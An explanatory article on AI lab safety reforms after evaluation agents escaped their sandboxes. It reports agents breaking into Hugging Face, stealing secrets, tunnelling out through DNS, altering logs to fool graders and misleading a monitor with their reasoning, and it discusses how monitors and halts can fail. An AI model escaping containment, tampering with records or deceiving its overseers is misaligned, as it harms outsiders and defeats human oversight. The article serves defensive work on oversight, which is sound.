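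OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more demanding version, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is sensible because human testers may miss routes that a model would try. OpenAI also recommends testing every service a model could access, such as a store of saved web pages, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

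Such tests can miss escape routes. OpenAI had already attacked its own research systems during its August pause, but on 20 September a model got out through DNS, the service that looks up the addresses of websites. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the model used DNS requests to communicate with an outside chatbot. Engineers often leave DNS open because so much software needs it, which makes it easy to forget when they block ordinary web traffic. A clean result means only that the testers found no route, so they should keep looking.

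AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is building finer controls into its simulated networks so that agents can reach only what they need. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards.

### Tasks that an agent can abandon

An agent with an impossible task needs an acceptable way to stop. Suppose it earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for failing or giving up. If a forbidden route has a 1 per cent chance of producing the answer, trying it earns 0.01 points on average and stopping earns nothing, so training with this scoring rule rewards the agent for continuing.

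Giving 0.2 points for stopping would make a 1 per cent gamble unattractive. But it would also reward the agent for abandoning any legitimate task it had less than a 20 per cent chance of solving, and those may be the tasks researchers most want it to attempt. A better rule would reward stopping only when the task is broken and penalise forbidden methods even when they work. Somebody would then have to determine which tasks are broken, and that is hard in a test like ExploitGym, where a task that no model has solved may be impossible or just very difficult.

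OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. AISI is adding checks that a task's intended solution works. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a broken exercise with no permitted solution, though Anthropic warns that other gaps in its testing are likely.

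These changes may reduce the pressure that led agents to leave their sandboxes, but isolation is still needed because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even on solvable tasks.

### Permissions that change with the model

AISI's outdated decision to allow open internet access shows why permissions need regular review. The review should happen whenever tests show that a model has become much better at something dangerous, and before the model inherits its predecessor's access. An annual review would be too slow because developers release new models every few weeks.

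OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if the company never plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

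The rule worked for Astra, but it did not apply until nearly four weeks after other models had broken into Hugging Face. A threshold does not protect against a model that can do serious harm without reaching it. Developers also need lower thresholds that trigger smaller changes, such as removing a shared credential or ending access to an outside service.

### Watching and halting

A developer has to monitor a run to notice that it is dangerous and halt it. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When it replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.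 OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that attack, so this was an easier test than a new incident would be.

In September, the system flagged a new incident, the DNS breach, within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. This is much better evidence than the replay, though it is only one case. Anthropic got mixed results when it tested its own monitors on its earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the bad behaviour reliably, but the one misled by Mythos 5's written reasoning, which reviews records afterwards, did not. AISI had only general security monitoring in July and is now introducing a system that watches each evaluation as it runs.

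An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the tests. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin to stop the tests until 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. If staff had paused the tests half an hour after the alert, about two hours before the theft, they would probably have prevented it. The new rule might not have covered this alert, however, since it applies to likely violations of a critical security boundary.

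Staff also had trouble finding everything they needed to stop. By 23 July, they had reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, but six days later they found another version still in use. They also had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disable 311 file stores the agents were using for messages.

### The 35-second halt

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws that permission, the software refuses further requests.

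Researchers constantly write and change their own programs, so a halt that relied on each program to shut itself down would sometimes fail. Control Room instead puts the check in the software that every program must use to get an answer from a model. That software stores recent permissions to avoid asking about every request, so the halt takes up to 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

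If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, which should make a forgotten copy easier to find.

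The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. A halt that meets every target could therefore take

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds,

or just over an hour. That would be fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, like the one on Hugging Face. It would be far too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Only a limit that applies before the agent acts can prevent that kind of damage.

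CIOL also notes that the research program may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files, the script might carry on, much as the deletion did after the Claude Code user ordered it to stop. A complete halt would also have to end running programs, cancel credentials and close network connections.

### Who may restart, and how to rehearse

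Restarting a run needs as much care as stopping one, as OpenAI learned in July. The company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Ideally, anyone who sees danger should be able to stop a run, but only someone who knows what went wrong and has no deadline that depends on the decision should be able to approve a restart.

A team can rehearse all of this with a drill. Security staff produce a harmless signal that looks like a serious breach, preferably at night and without warning the people on call. They then measure how long it takes for the alert to arrive, for someone to answer it and for the last copy of the model to stop. Even ten successful drills in a row don't prove much, because a failure rate as high as 26 per cent would still be plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level. A year of successful weekly drills would bring that figure below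 6 per cent.

OpenAI is adding automatic probes that check whether its controls work, which covers the technical part of what a drill tests. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people on call don't respond. This would help when nobody wakes up to an alert, which is one of the most common results of night-time drills.

### Searching old records and publishing incidents

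A developer that discovers one accident should look for others. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed the fourth incident because an AI agent that helped select the transcripts left out a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

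The wider search is reassuring, but it can't rule out an incident that left none of the signs the first scan checked for. It also depended on Anthropic having kept the records. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to fool an automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The company now recommends storing records so that nobody can change them once they are written. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

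Disclosing an incident can help other organisations recognise incidents of their own. After Hugging Face announced its intrusion, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Together, these details showed that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

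Publication also makes later accidents easier to foresee, so a testing company can no longer plausibly argue that nobody could have expected an agent to attack a stranger. Anthropic plans to publish regular findings about its models' behaviour, with set criteria for what it reports and when. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

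### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries often require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the hacking exercise, the main claim might be that the run will not harm outsiders. Supporting claims could be that the agent can't reach the internet even if its sandbox fails, and that staff can halt it within a stated time. The evidence would include the results of last night's connection test and of recent drills.

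A good safety case also states its assumptions. This one might assume that the agent is no better at hacking than the models that tested the sandbox. When a stronger model arrives, the assumption no longer holds and the team has to make the case again. AISI's decision about internet access would have been harder to leave in place if someone had written down which models it applied to.

In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable. By November, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

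Safety cases can become a formality. The people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and at OpenAI the company itself approves the result, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees safety decisions. One recent decision suggests that reviews can stop a release. In October, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have served users well.

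### What has been tested, and what it cost

The reforms differ a great deal in how much evidence supports them.

| Evidence | Measures |
|---|---|
| Worked in a real incident | OpenAI's new monitoring, in September; AISI's shutdown of all its runs within an hour, in July |
| Failed in a real incident | OpenAI's rebuilt network isolation, in September |
| Tested on records of past incidents | OpenAI's monitoring; Anthropic's monitors, with mixed results |
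| Announced as in use, without published test results | Control Room's 35-second limit; the 30-minute rule; approved safety cases for research jobs |
| Planned or in development | OpenAI's automatic shutdown when nobody answers; AISI's live monitoring and finer network controls |

Control Room is the hardest of these to judge. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of Control Room's speed, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A halt that worked within 35 seconds in a test with few jobs running might take longer with thousands.

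The costs are easier to see. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused development over safety. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of that month, and many other jobs were waiting for their teams to move them to more secure systems. The September breach led to a further pause of 11 days. OpenAI describes the cost as "great" but has not given a total.

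OpenAI says its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company didn't say how much of its total computing it monitors. If the monitored work accounted for half the total, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to OpenAI's total computing.

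A small company that uses agents can test a sandbox's connections before each run, let its agents report that a task is impossible, and give one person on each shift the authority to stop the agents, even if it can't build its own Control Room or keep three teams on call at night. These precautions require a few hours of work, so under Learned Hand's formula they would be worth taking even if the chance of a serious accident were very small.
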